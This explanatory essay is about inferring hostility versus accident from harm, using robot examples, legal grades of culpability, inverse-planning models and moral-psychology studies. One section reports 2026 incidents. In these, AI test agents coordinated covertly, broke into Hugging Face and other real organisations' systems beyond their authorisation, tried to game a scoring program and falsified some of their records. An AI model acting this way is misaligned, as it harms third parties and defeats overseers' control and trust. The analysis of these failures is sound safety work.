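An opponent model can represent these grades with three quantities: the agent's estimate of the risk, the weight it gives to the victim's welfare, and the effort it spends on checking. Suppose the gap saves A two minutes and rebuilding the stack costs B 60. A drives into the gap if

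$$s > w \cdot \hat{p} \cdot L$$

where s is the time A saves, p̂ is A's estimate of the chance of a collision, L is B's loss, and w is the weight A gives to that loss. A weight of 1 means that A counts a minute of B's time as equal to a minute of its own, and 0 means that it ignores B's time. A negative weight means that A benefits when B loses, as it could if A's contractor earns more from the delay. One setting for each version of the case is:

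| Grade | Estimate of the risk | Weight on B's loss | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 99% | −0.1 | Measured the gap |
| Knowledge | 99% | 0 | Measured the gap |
| Recklessness | 30% | 0.1 | Took a blurred image |
| Negligence | 3% | 1 | None |
| No fault | 1% | 1 | Measured, but the sensor was wrong |

All of these robots drive into the gap. The reckless robot does so because the expected harm, weighted at 0.1, comes to 1.8 minutes, just under the two minutes it saves. The negligent robot gives harm to B ten times the weight, but it assumes the average risk for all gaps in the warehouse, 3%, so its weighted harm is also 1.8 minutes.

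The robots respond differently when conditions change. If B sends every robot the true width of the gap, the estimate rises to 99% for all of them. The negligent robot now expects B to lose 59 minutes and stops. The reckless robot also stops, because its weighted figure for B's loss rises to 5.9 minutes. The knowing robot carries on because it gives B's loss no weight, but it will take another route as soon as that route is quicker. The purposeful robot would drive into the gap even if doing so took five extra minutes, because it values the damage at 5.9 minutes.

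The checking column shows why the negligent robot is at fault even though its estimate was correct on average. Suppose that measuring takes half a minute and that 3% of gaps are too narrow, so that a robot entering one of them is certain to hit something. Each time measuring prevents a collision, B saves 60 minutes and A loses the two minutes gained by the shortcut, for a net benefit of 58 minutes. Averaged over all gaps, measuring saves 1.74 minutes and takes half a minute. A robot that gave B's time full weight should therefore have measured.

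For a robot with a weight of 0.1, the same calculation gives a benefit of only 0.12 minutes, so it has no reason to measure. A robot may therefore fail to check because its planning routine is bad or because it gives little weight to the victim, and B cannot tell which from one collision. Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, describes negligence as a failure of planning, in which someone carries out a plan they would have rejected if they had thought it through properly. He notes that psychologists have studied negligence far less than intentional and accidental harm. Their standard experiment combines a good or bad intention with a good or bad outcome, and it has no condition for a person who meant well but failed to check for risks.

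These settings are only examples. A purposeful agent may think it is unlikely to succeed, as the long-range assassin did. A reckless agent may care a lot about the victim but overestimate the importance of its own errand. The quantities also don't capture what the Code means by "unjustifiable" and "reasonable", so somebody still has to decide how much weight A should have given B's crates and how much checking was enough.

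### What goes wrong with only "hostile" and "noise"

Suppose B is judging a careless robot that knocks over a stack on 30% of its trips. B uses the model from the opening section, in which hostile agents do harm 95% of the time and friendly ones 5%.

Each collision multiplies the odds of hostility by 19, and each clean trip divides them by 19. If the robot makes ten trips and causes three collisions, the seven clean trips outweigh the collisions, and the probability of hostility falls from 10% to less than one in a million. B concludes that the robot is friendly but unlucky and expects about five collisions in the next 100 trips, but there will be about 30. Each collision takes an hour of B's time, so B loses about 25 more hours than its model predicted, and it has no reason to ask for a change in how the robot plans its routes.

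B makes the opposite error with a careless robot that hits the stack on seven trips out of ten. B becomes more than 99.9% sure that the robot is hostile and starts to retaliate, though a message giving the width of the gap might have ended the collisions. More data makes both errors worse, because B's model allows only two types of robot and B becomes more confident in its choice with every trip.

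Adding a third type corrects much of this. Suppose B assumes at first that 80% of robots are friendly, 10% are hostile and 10% are careless, and that careless robots collide on 30% of trips. After three collisions in ten trips, B gives a 76% probability to carelessness and expects about 24 collisions in the next 100 trips. B can then send the robot the width of the gap and watch how the robot responds. Another collision at the same gap would reflect much worse on the robot, because ignorance of the risk could no longer explain it.

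### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had been told to exploit flaws in test software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a Redwood Research researcher found on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

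The first accounts made the break-in sound close to an innocent mistake. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and had been looking for answers to the test. METR later examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, and the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. In both accounts, the agents intended the break-in because it was a means to an end. The trouble it caused Hugging Face was a side effect, since it did not help them.

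The agents differed in how aware they were that they lacked permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then returned to the goal of a solution, which resembles recklessness. Another agent, quoted in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), was closer to knowledge. It wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A third hesitated until another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation, although that agent had no power to authorise anything.

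Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", so agents reading the board had access to the relevant facts. Axios describes another agent that would not delete or reboot Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its unauthorised access. In the three-quantity model, this agent gave the victim enough weight to rule out the worst damage, but not enough to make it leave.

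The agents also mistakenly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the hidden string. OpenAI says that the whole effort did nothing for their scores. This mistake explains why they attacked, but it doesn't lower their grade of culpability, because it concerned their own reward and not the harm to Hugging Face or their right to be there.

The transcripts are unusually rich evidence, but an agent's written reasoning may not fully reflect what produced its behaviour. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified parts of the records, apparently as small tests.

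OpenAI's own fault is a separate matter. Its purpose was to measure what the models could do, with fewer safeguards than it applies to public products. By its own account, an internal team saw in late May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the board, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had built a new board. The repair had removed some technical weaknesses but had not changed how the agents behaved when stuck. B makes the same error when it treats a careless robot's collisions as noise.

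OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. If so, the charge against them is negligence. Anyone who had understood the signs in May and let the tests continue would be closer to recklessness. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations, so in terms of the model, it skipped an easy check. It now estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards from the investigation, so this part rests on OpenAI's account.

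### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. The models set out to break into systems they took for practice targets, much as A flattened B's crates because the inventory listed them as A's own.

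The three models involved responded differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- **Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, and it did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. That may have been a sincere belief about permission. In the other two, its conduct after that point looks like knowledge.
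- **Mythos 5** noted early on that publishing a harmful software package would be "NOT okay" if it was on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems.
- **An internal test model** broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

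Mythos 5 is the hardest case to grade. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is untrue. If Mythos 5 did believe it was in a simulation, it did not knowingly attack anyone. But under the Code, a belief is reasonable only if the person was neither reckless nor negligent in holding it, and a correct date is poor evidence that the world is simulated. The model had identified the danger itself, which gave it a strong reason to look for better evidence, but it never went back to the question. Anthropic thinks the model's conduct fell short whatever it believed.

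The internal model stopped when it judged it more likely that it was doing real harm, as the negligent robot does when it learns the width of the gap, although Anthropic says the model had already gone further than the company would want. Opus 4.7 got similar information and carried on. This kind of evidence separates a mistaken belief from indifference, but it comes from six runs in three scenarios, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from them.

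Anthropic reports that it did not intend or foresee the intrusions, but that it and Irregular could have tested every route to the internet before starting, monitored the evaluations as they ran, and read the logs more thoroughly. The earliest intrusions dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July, within two days of starting to look, which is good evidence of negligence. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' alignment, meaning how well their aims match what their developers want. That judgment fits the false prompts better than it fits the Opus 4.7 runs.

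The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. If they had, they would have found unauthorised access in their logs, but no sign that the intruder's instructions had described a simulation.

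## How noise and mistake terms let an observer infer an accident

In inverse planning, an observer infers an agent's goals and beliefs by working out which ones would have made its actions sensible. The observer does this by applying Bayes' rule to a model of how agents turn goals into actions. The model also has to allow for error, since an agent that never erred could do accidental harm only through bad luck. Where the modeller puts the error affects which harms the observer judges hostile.

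### Running a planner backwards

Suppose robot A comes to a fork in the warehouse where both aisles lead to the loading bay. The clear aisle takes 4 minutes, and the other, which runs through B's stack, takes 6. B considers two goals A might have, reaching the bay or knocking over the stack, and plans the best route for each. If A's goal is to knock over the stack, the aisle with the stack takes 3 minutes, and the clear aisle takes 7 because A has to double back.

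If B assumed perfect planning, a turn towards the stack would prove that A was hostile, because no robot heading for the bay would choose the slower aisle. Most models avoid this by assuming a Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks better actions more often but not always:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Q is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the best plan for goal g. In this example, Q is minus the number of minutes. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the best action.

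With β = 1, a robot heading for the bay turns towards the stack 12% of the time, and a robot that wants to hit the stack turns towards it 98% of the time. If 10% of robots want to hit the stack, Bayes' rule gives a 48% probability that A does, given that it turned that way. The same turn gives 27% with β = 0.5 and 86% with β = 2, because a higher β means B assumes A makes fewer mistakes. B repeats the calculation at the next junction, using the posterior from this one as its prior.

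*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version of this formula to infer an agent's goals and beliefs together. B chose between two goals, but inverse reinforcement learning uses the same reasoning to infer the agent's whole reward, which assigns a number to every result the agent might bring about.

### Why noisy choice makes large harms look hostile

Suppose A can either harm B or leave B alone, and gains the same amount for itself either way. A friendly agent values B's welfare at +1 and a hostile agent values it at −1. If the harm has size H, harming B is worth −H to the friendly agent and +H to the hostile one, and leaving B alone is worth 0 to both. The Boltzmann formula then gives

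$$P(E \mid F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta H}}, \qquad P(E \mid H\!ostile) = \frac{e^{\beta H}}{1+e^{\beta H}}$$

When B divides the hostile probability by the friendly one, the denominators cancel and leave a likelihood ratio of exp(βH). The evidence for hostility therefore grows exponentially with the size of the harm.

An execution slip with a fixed probability works differently. With the 5% slip rate from the opening section, the ratio is 19 however large the harm is. A third possibility is that the agent chooses noisily and its chosen move then flips 5% of the time. With β = 1 and a 10% prior, the three models give these probabilities of hostility:

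| Size of harm | Boltzmann noise only | Fixed 5% slip only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 68% | 21% |
| 3 | 69% | 68% | 52% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 65% |

When the model includes both sources of error, the probability of hostility still rises as the harm gets worse but never passes 68%, because a friendly agent always has at least a 5% chance of causing the harm by a slip. An observer that leaves out the slip term can become almost certain of hostility after one serious accident.

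The right noise model depends on what causes the error. Under Boltzmann noise, a friendly agent errs less often when more is at stake, causing a harm of size 1 about 27% of the time and a harm of size 5 less than 1% of the time. This is reasonable for errors that care can prevent, such as choosing the wrong route in a hurry, but not for a worn brake, which fails as often beside an expensive stack as beside a cheap one. Testing whether people themselves judge worse harms to be more intentional requires experiments.

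B also has to choose β, and a wrong value distorts what B infers about A's motives. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that choices of this kind depend on the reward only through its product with β. If only B's welfare is at stake, a robot that gives B's loss full weight but chooses less reliably (β = 0.5) behaves exactly like one that gives it half weight and chooses more reliably (β = 1), so B cannot tell them apart. Watching A trade its own time against B's helps, because β scales the weights on both and leaves their ratio unchanged.

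### Errors that last for more than one step

Models usually draw Boltzmann noise and slips independently at each step, whereas a false belief or a bad plan can last through a whole journey. The length of a deviation is therefore evidence about its cause. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who leaves the house and then turns back for their keys. If they turn back after one step, they may have made a mistaken movement. If they get as far as the bus stop first, a mistaken plan is more likely.

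Suppose 10% of the warehouse robots are hostile, 2% are friendly but have an inventory that wrongly lists B's crates as their own empties, and 88% are friendly with a correct inventory. Each robot has a 5% chance of a slip at each step. After A takes one step towards the stack, there is a 60% chance that A is hostile, a 28% chance that it slipped and a 12% chance that its inventory is wrong.

If A keeps going for five steps and could have turned away at each, a friendly robot with a correct inventory would have had to slip five times in a row. The probability of that explanation falls to about three in a million. The probability of hostility rises to 83%, and that of a false inventory rises to 17%.

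Now suppose B's model has no term for false beliefs, so B assumes that the friendly robots, which make up 90% of the total, all have correct inventories. After five steps, B is more than 99.999% sure that A is hostile. An observer infers hostility from a harm when its model has no other explanation that fits.

The worn brake's failures are not independent, so B would have to include the brake's state as a separate latent variable that persists from one step to the next.

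B can then use evidence that has nothing to do with A's motives. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* gives the example of a friend who is late for coffee, perhaps because they don't want to come or perhaps because the metro is delayed. Transport news changes how likely it is that the friend is avoiding you, even though the news depends only on the metro. B can use a maintenance report on A in the same way. If friendly robots with worn brakes hit the stack half the time, then after one collision, learning that A's brake was worn lowers the probability that A is hostile from 68% to 17%.

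### Testing models of mistakes against human judgments

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models mistakes as errors in planning. The modelled agent runs a noisy search over a limited number of possibilities, carries out the partial plan it finds, and then plans again. Such an agent can walk into a dead end while trying to reach its goal.

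Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, starts with many guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the observation. It drops weak guesses when too few strong ones remain, and it can bring back a discarded goal that later becomes plausible. The observer doesn't need to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance.

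In a pilot study, eight people watched ten recordings of an agent in a maze. The agent wanted one of three gems, some behind locked doors, and each key opened only one door. In six recordings the agent planned badly or failed. The algorithm's estimates of the goal correlated with people's average judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. In one recording, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed. People took this as a sign that it wanted the blue gem, but the Boltzmann model still rated the yellow one more likely, because it treats undoing an earlier move as fairly likely noise.

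Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured accuracy, including on a simulated attack on up to ten computer servers with 20 possible goals, such as vandalism or data theft. Three-quarters of the way through, their algorithm ranked the true goal first in 87% of cases. An ordinary Boltzmann model scored 5%, which is chance, largely because its calculations had not converged on so large a problem. A second Boltzmann model, which was given the observed path in advance to make the calculations manageable, scored 100%. The algorithm's main advantage in this test was therefore computational. The pilot, though it had only eight participants, is better evidence that people expect others to plan imperfectly.

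Alanqary and colleagues extended the model to three levels of error:

- **Goals.** At each step, the agent may temporarily swap its goal for a similar one, as when someone tries to spell "pear" and has "paer" in mind.
- **Plans.** The agent looks only a limited distance ahead, as in the 2020 model.
- **Actions.** With a fixed probability, the agent carries out a random action in place of the one it planned.

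The model also allows for perception errors.

To find out which terms mattered, they compared the full model with versions that each lacked one kind of mistake, and with a Boltzmann model. They analysed the answers of 18 people who watched the gem maze and 27 who watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Each experiment had 16 recordings, some without errors and the rest with particular mistakes.

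In one maze recording, the agent wanted the red gem but used its only key on the first of two doors, which left the gem out of reach. People recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would fail. The Boltzmann model instead assigned more probability to the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. When an agent spelled "paer", people inferred that it meant "pear", but the model gave higher probability to words such as "reap", which took fewer moves to spell from there.

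Across all recordings, the full model correlated with people's judgments at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, better than any of the alternatives. Its advantage was less consistent across separate kinds of mistake. In the maze, models with only action noise did slightly better than the full model on mistaken actions but much worse on mistaken plans. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that noise could explain these errors because they took only one or two moves to undo. The version without slips did worst there.

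The value of β that best matched people's judgments also differed between tasks, from 0.125 in the maze, the lowest value tested, to 2 with the blocks. Both tasks subtracted one point per action, so different reward units don't explain the gap. There is therefore little reason to expect a β fitted in one setting to work in another.

People inferred goals well but were not good at diagnosing errors. When Alanqary and colleagues asked whether a mistake had occurred, people noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with the blocks, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. The researchers had built the recordings to show the kinds of mistakes the model represents, and nobody in them was harmed. The results support giving an observer separate terms for error, but they don't establish how well people take error into account when excusing harm.

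Later work has mostly widened what an observer can infer and what it can use as evidence. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to translate written descriptions into code, and a planner to infer the goal. That would help an observer that has testimony but no footage, although the stories described players collecting keys, not making errors. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers goals and beliefs together, as the false inventory requires. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a method for robots that learn from demonstrations, represents goals as open-ended programs and allows for limited rationality in both the choice of steps and the movements that carry them out.

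### Why behaviour alone cannot separate motives from errors

Every calculation so far assumed something about how agents err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot avoid such assumptions, however much behaviour it sees. They divide an agent into a reward R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and errors. The agent's policy is p(R).

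The argument assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and how the environment works, so further observation would add nothing. The observer still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

An observer cannot rule out any reward from behaviour alone, because for every reward, some planner produces the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy.

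The fixed-slip model has a version of this problem. A friendly robot with a 5% slip rate leaves B's crates alone 95% of the time, and so does a hostile robot with a 95% slip rate. B could not tell them apart however many trips it watched, and it rules out the hostile robot only because it assumes that slips are rare. The same ambiguity arises in the Boltzmann model if B allows a negative β, since an agent that wants to do harm but reliably picks the worse action for that goal behaves like one that wants to help and reliably picks the better action for its goal.

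Scientists usually deal with too many possible explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so the policy's own complexity sets a rough minimum. Three absurd explanations come close to it:

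- The agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs the policy regardless.
- The agent wants exactly what it does at every moment, and its planner takes whatever gives the most immediate reward.
- The agent hates everything it does, and its planner always takes the worst action.

If A wants exactly what it does at every moment, it wanted every collision, and it has never had an accident.

Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't reliably distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a planner and a reward produce the policy, B can reverse the sign of both and get the same policy with a few more characters of code.

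People would accept an explanation in which A has reasonable aims and makes ordinary errors. In the last step of their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its size. For human agents, that includes details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. The simple absurd explanations and the reversed pair exist even if this conjecture is false.

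One objection is that simplicity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a specially designed language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. Their results apply to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, as most ordinary languages can.

Another objection is that the argument may apply equally to physics, where researchers have made progress anyway. Physicists divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and they too could choose absurd divisions, such as a law that merely lists everything that happens. If simplicity can't exclude those either, the difficulty isn't special to motives. But a physicist who chooses an odd division can still predict the next observation, while B needs the correct division even when its predictions are perfect, because it has to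 decide whether to help A avoid collisions or defend itself against A.

A more practical reply is to use cases in which agents' rewards are known to learn how they err. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes this approach and acknowledges that any method must either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data. B could study robots whose instructions it has read and apply what it learns to A. It would still have to assume that A errs as those robots do, but that is weaker than assuming a formula.

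The theorem concerns only behaviour, so B can also look for other evidence. B can inspect the brake or read the inventory to learn something about A's planner that it could not learn from any record of A's movements. Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge one another's aims and errors and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and propose looking for the smallest set that would be enough.

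B cannot tell from a good fit to the data whether it has chosen the right assumptions. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), if a policy gives every action some probability, there is a reward that explains it as Boltzmann-style choice, even if the agent doesn't choose that way. The resulting reward may not be the agent's real one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from rewards to an agent's model of the world, and examines which actions remain possible given what the observer cannot determine. B might likewise consider what A could still do and choose a response that works tolerably whether A is hostile or mistaken, such as moving the stack.

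### Effort as evidence of a wish to harm

People seem to assume that agents do not exert effort without a reason. *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) builds a model of moral judgment on this assumption. Its videos show an agent, a second figure called the patient, and a fireball. The fireball burns the patient, who cannot see it. The agent can see the fireball and is immune to it.

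In the model, an agent's utility is its reward minus its physical effort, measured by the force it applies. A rational agent that goes to great effort to push the patient into the fireball must expect a large reward from the harm. The observer therefore estimates how much the agent wanted the harm by adding up the effort that went into causing it, leaving out effort such as running in circles beforehand. Blame rises with this estimate.

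Iliev and colleagues had earlier linked blame directly to visible features, such as how far the agent travelled. Sosa and colleagues argue that distance matters because it is evidence of what the agent wants. Two agents who travel equally far can exert different amounts of force, so the two accounts can give different predictions. Sosa and colleagues report that their model captured people's judgments of the videos. The published version, which covers three experiments, also considers the extent to which the agent's action caused the harm.

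The same reasoning limits what A's motives could be. Suppose A takes a five-minute detour to reach B's stack, and the collision delays B by 60 minutes. A slip would not normally follow such a detour. If A made the detour to cause the collision, it values each minute B loses at no less than a twelfth of a minute of its own, which is a weight of about −0.08 or lower in the model used earlier for the Code's grades.

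Effort is weaker evidence against a mistaken belief. A robot that thinks the crates are its own empty crates will also drive across the warehouse to flatten them, and B would infer from the trip that the robot hates B. The videos exclude this possibility because the agent can see the fireball. Low effort doesn't prove innocence either, because if A can knock over the stack by nudging it on the way past, the observer learns very little about how much A wanted it to fall.

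### An adviser who may be mistaken or lying

Advice can do harm too, and the recipient may be unable to tell an honest error from a lie. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, created this situation with 16 pairs of male volunteers. The player in each pair predicted whether a lottery would come out blue or green, using a pie chart that showed the true odds, which ranged from 55:45 to 75:25. The adviser received a tip about the result that was right 80% of the time, then held up a blue or green card.

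The player earned more as his score rose, with a bonus above 65 points and a larger one above 115. The adviser earned his best bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, and a smaller one if the player finished between 95 and 110. The adviser therefore had reason to help at first and to mislead once the score reached his bonus range. The player knew the adviser had incentives that might change, but not what they were.

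An honest adviser in this game gives a wrong card 20% of the time, and one who always reverses his tip does so 80% of the time. If an observer starts with a 10% probability that the adviser is deceitful, one wrong card raises it to 31%, two in a row to 64%, and three to 88%. This calculation assumes the adviser's intentions stay fixed, but most advisers' intentions changed during the experiment.

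Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 models of how players learned. In the best-fitting model, the player tracks how accurate the advice is and how quickly the adviser's intentions seem to be changing. When the intentions seem to change quickly, the player updates his view of the advice faster and makes less predictable choices. Simpler models, including one with a constant rate of learning, did worse.

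Afterwards, four advisers said they had meant to help, and their advice was right 85% of the time. Nine had followed their changing incentives and were right 74% of the time. Three had tried to confuse the player from the start and were right 56% of the time. Only these three earned the best bonus.

In a control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and drew cards from six decks, some right 80% of the time and others only 20%. The player could see which deck each card came from. A deck that is usually wrong is as useful as one that is usually right, since the player can do the opposite. Players still gave the cards less weight than they gave deliberate advice, and predicted 64% of the results correctly, compared with 73% in the main task. Diaconescu and colleagues conclude that people rely more on advice when someone gives it intentionally. However, players had to learn about six decks in the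 control task but only one adviser in the main task, so intention may not explain the whole gap.

Eight times during the game, players rated the adviser as helpful, misleading or uninformative, and the model's estimate of the advice's accuracy predicted those ratings. But the model has no separate term for honest error, so it treats an adviser who is right 56% of the time because he is trying to confuse the player the same as one who means well but has poor information. To distinguish them, the player would need to know how good the adviser's information was, or notice that the bad advice came when the adviser stood to gain from it.

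## How people weigh intent against outcome

After B infers what A meant to do, it still has to decide how much that intent matters compared with the outcome, an hour of lost work. Psychologists study this decision separately from the inference by telling people what the agent was thinking. They vary the agent's intent and the outcome independently and ask people to judge the act.

### Crossing intent with outcome

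In the standard design, each story has four versions. In the accidental version of a story from *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms* (Patil and Trémolière, 2021), Matilda is walking past a neighbour's swimming pool when she sees a child about to dive into the shallow end. She believes it is the deep end because of a label on the side of the pool. She says nothing, and the child breaks his neck. The harm is intentional if she correctly believes the water is shallow, and attempted if she believes it is shallow but it is deep. In the fourth version, she correctly believes the water is deep, and nobody is hurt.

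The accident here is a mistaken belief, like the false inventory. Most stories in this line of research also involve a mistaken belief, so they show more about how people judge false beliefs than how they judge slips.

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, gave 40 such stories to 27 students at Beijing Normal University. Each student read all four versions of every story and rated the agent's action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). The average ratings were:

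| | Harmless outcome | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral intent** | 5.86 (no harm) | 3.48 (accidental harm) |
| **Harmful intent** | 2.32 (attempted harm) | 1.29 (successful harm) |

Changing the intent from neutral to harmful lowered the rating by 2.9 points on average, and changing the outcome in the same way lowered it by 1.7. The students also rated a failed attempt that hurt nobody as less permissible than an accident that injured someone. But a harmful outcome still took 2.4 points off the rating of an agent who meant no harm, compared with 1.0 for an agent who did. Part of that gap may come from the scale, since the failed attempt was already rated 2.32 and had little room to fall.

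The students saw every version of each story, so they could easily have noticed which details changed and given those details more weight than usual. Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, avoided this problem by assigning each of 623 people in China to one of the four conditions for all six stories. Participants rated how intentional the act was, how bad the outcome was, and how much blame the agent deserved. Ratings of intent predicted blame much more strongly than ratings of the outcome did (standardised coefficients of 0.70 and 0.26). The study did not test whether this holds in other societies.

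In another study, Li and colleagues varied whether people judged the event from an outsider's perspective or the victim's. Blame depended more on intent when people judged as outsiders and more on the outcome when they judged as the victim. B is the victim of A's collision, so the many experiments with uninvolved readers probably overstate how much a person in B's position would allow for A's intentions.

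### Wrongness and punishment

How much weight people give to intent also depends on which judgment the experimenter asks for. Cushman (2008) proposed in *Crime and Punishment* that people use two processes. In one, they examine the agent's mental state, and this largely determines how wrong or permissible they think the act was. In the other, they start from the harm and work out who caused it. Judgments of blame and punishment draw on both.

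Suppose two robots take the same corner at the same speed, each with a 40% chance of hitting a stack, and only one hits it. On Cushman's account, people would call the two decisions about equally wrong but give the robot that hit the stack a harsher punishment.

*The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* (Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues, 2022) tested the part of this account that concerns punishment. In one of its stories, Valerie has to drive home and asks Cindy to order her a non-alcoholic cocktail. Depending on the version, Cindy orders one she believes is alcohol-free or one she believes contains alcohol. Valerie then gets home safely, has an accident because she is unfit to drive, or has an accident while sober because she hits an animal. The last ending separates whether harm occurred from whether Cindy helped cause it.

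Gaboriaud and colleagues had 80 psychology students in France read 60 stories and give each agent between 0 and 6 penalty tokens. Intent, outcome and causation each affected the punishment, and the effect of intent depended on whether the agent had caused the harm. They had doubted that this interaction would generalise from Cushman's original data, where it explained only about 5% of the variation in punishment. They did not ask how wrong the acts were, so they could not test whether judgments of wrongness depend less on outcome than punishment does.

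The Beijing ratings fit the account less well. On that account, permissibility should depend mainly on intent, but the ratings for agents with neutral intentions fell from 5.86 to 3.48 when somebody was hurt. The students may have suspected negligence. A student who read that the child broke his neck may have decided that Matilda should have checked the water as well as the label, and would have been less likely to think so if the child had surfaced unhurt. If so, the outcome affected the ratings by changing how careful students thought she was. The experiment didn't measure whether students thought she was careless, so its results can't distinguish this explanation from a direct effect of the outcome.

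### A game in which the hand trembles

Cushman, Dreber, Wang and Costa (2009) removed most of this ambiguity in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*. One player divides $10 with another by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die usually produces a selfish split, one a fair split, and one a generous split, but each can produce any of the three. The second player sees which die the first chose and how it landed, and can then add to or subtract from the first player's earnings.

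A player who picks the fair die and rolls a selfish split has made something close to an execution error. The choice of die shows what the player was aiming for. Because the fair die is equally likely to give a selfish split whoever chose it, Bayes' rule implies that the roll itself should not change the second player's opinion of the first.

The roll still substantially affected how people responded. They punished selfish results that the other player had evidently not wanted, although they also considered which die the player had chosen. After comparing the game with control versions, Cushman and colleagues concluded that people hold a player who had at least some control over the division responsible for unlucky results.

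An observer can therefore punish an accident without believing that it was an attack. This makes it hard for A, or anyone else modelling B, to infer B's beliefs from its retaliation. B may have misjudged A's intent, or it may have judged it correctly and punished A for the damage anyway.

### Whether punishing accidents teaches care

Cushman has defended punishment for accidental harm as a form of teaching, because it can make the agent more careful next time.

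Suppose that driving carefully adds half a minute to each of A's trips and cuts A's chance of hitting B's stack from 10% to 2%. If B excuses every unintended collision, A saves half a minute per trip by driving carelessly. If B instead imposes a 60-minute penalty for every collision, A loses an average of 6 minutes per trip by driving carelessly and 1.7 minutes by driving carefully (1.2 in penalties and 0.5 in extra driving time). The penalty gives A a reason to drive carefully, and B doesn't need to find out what A intends or how carefully it drives.

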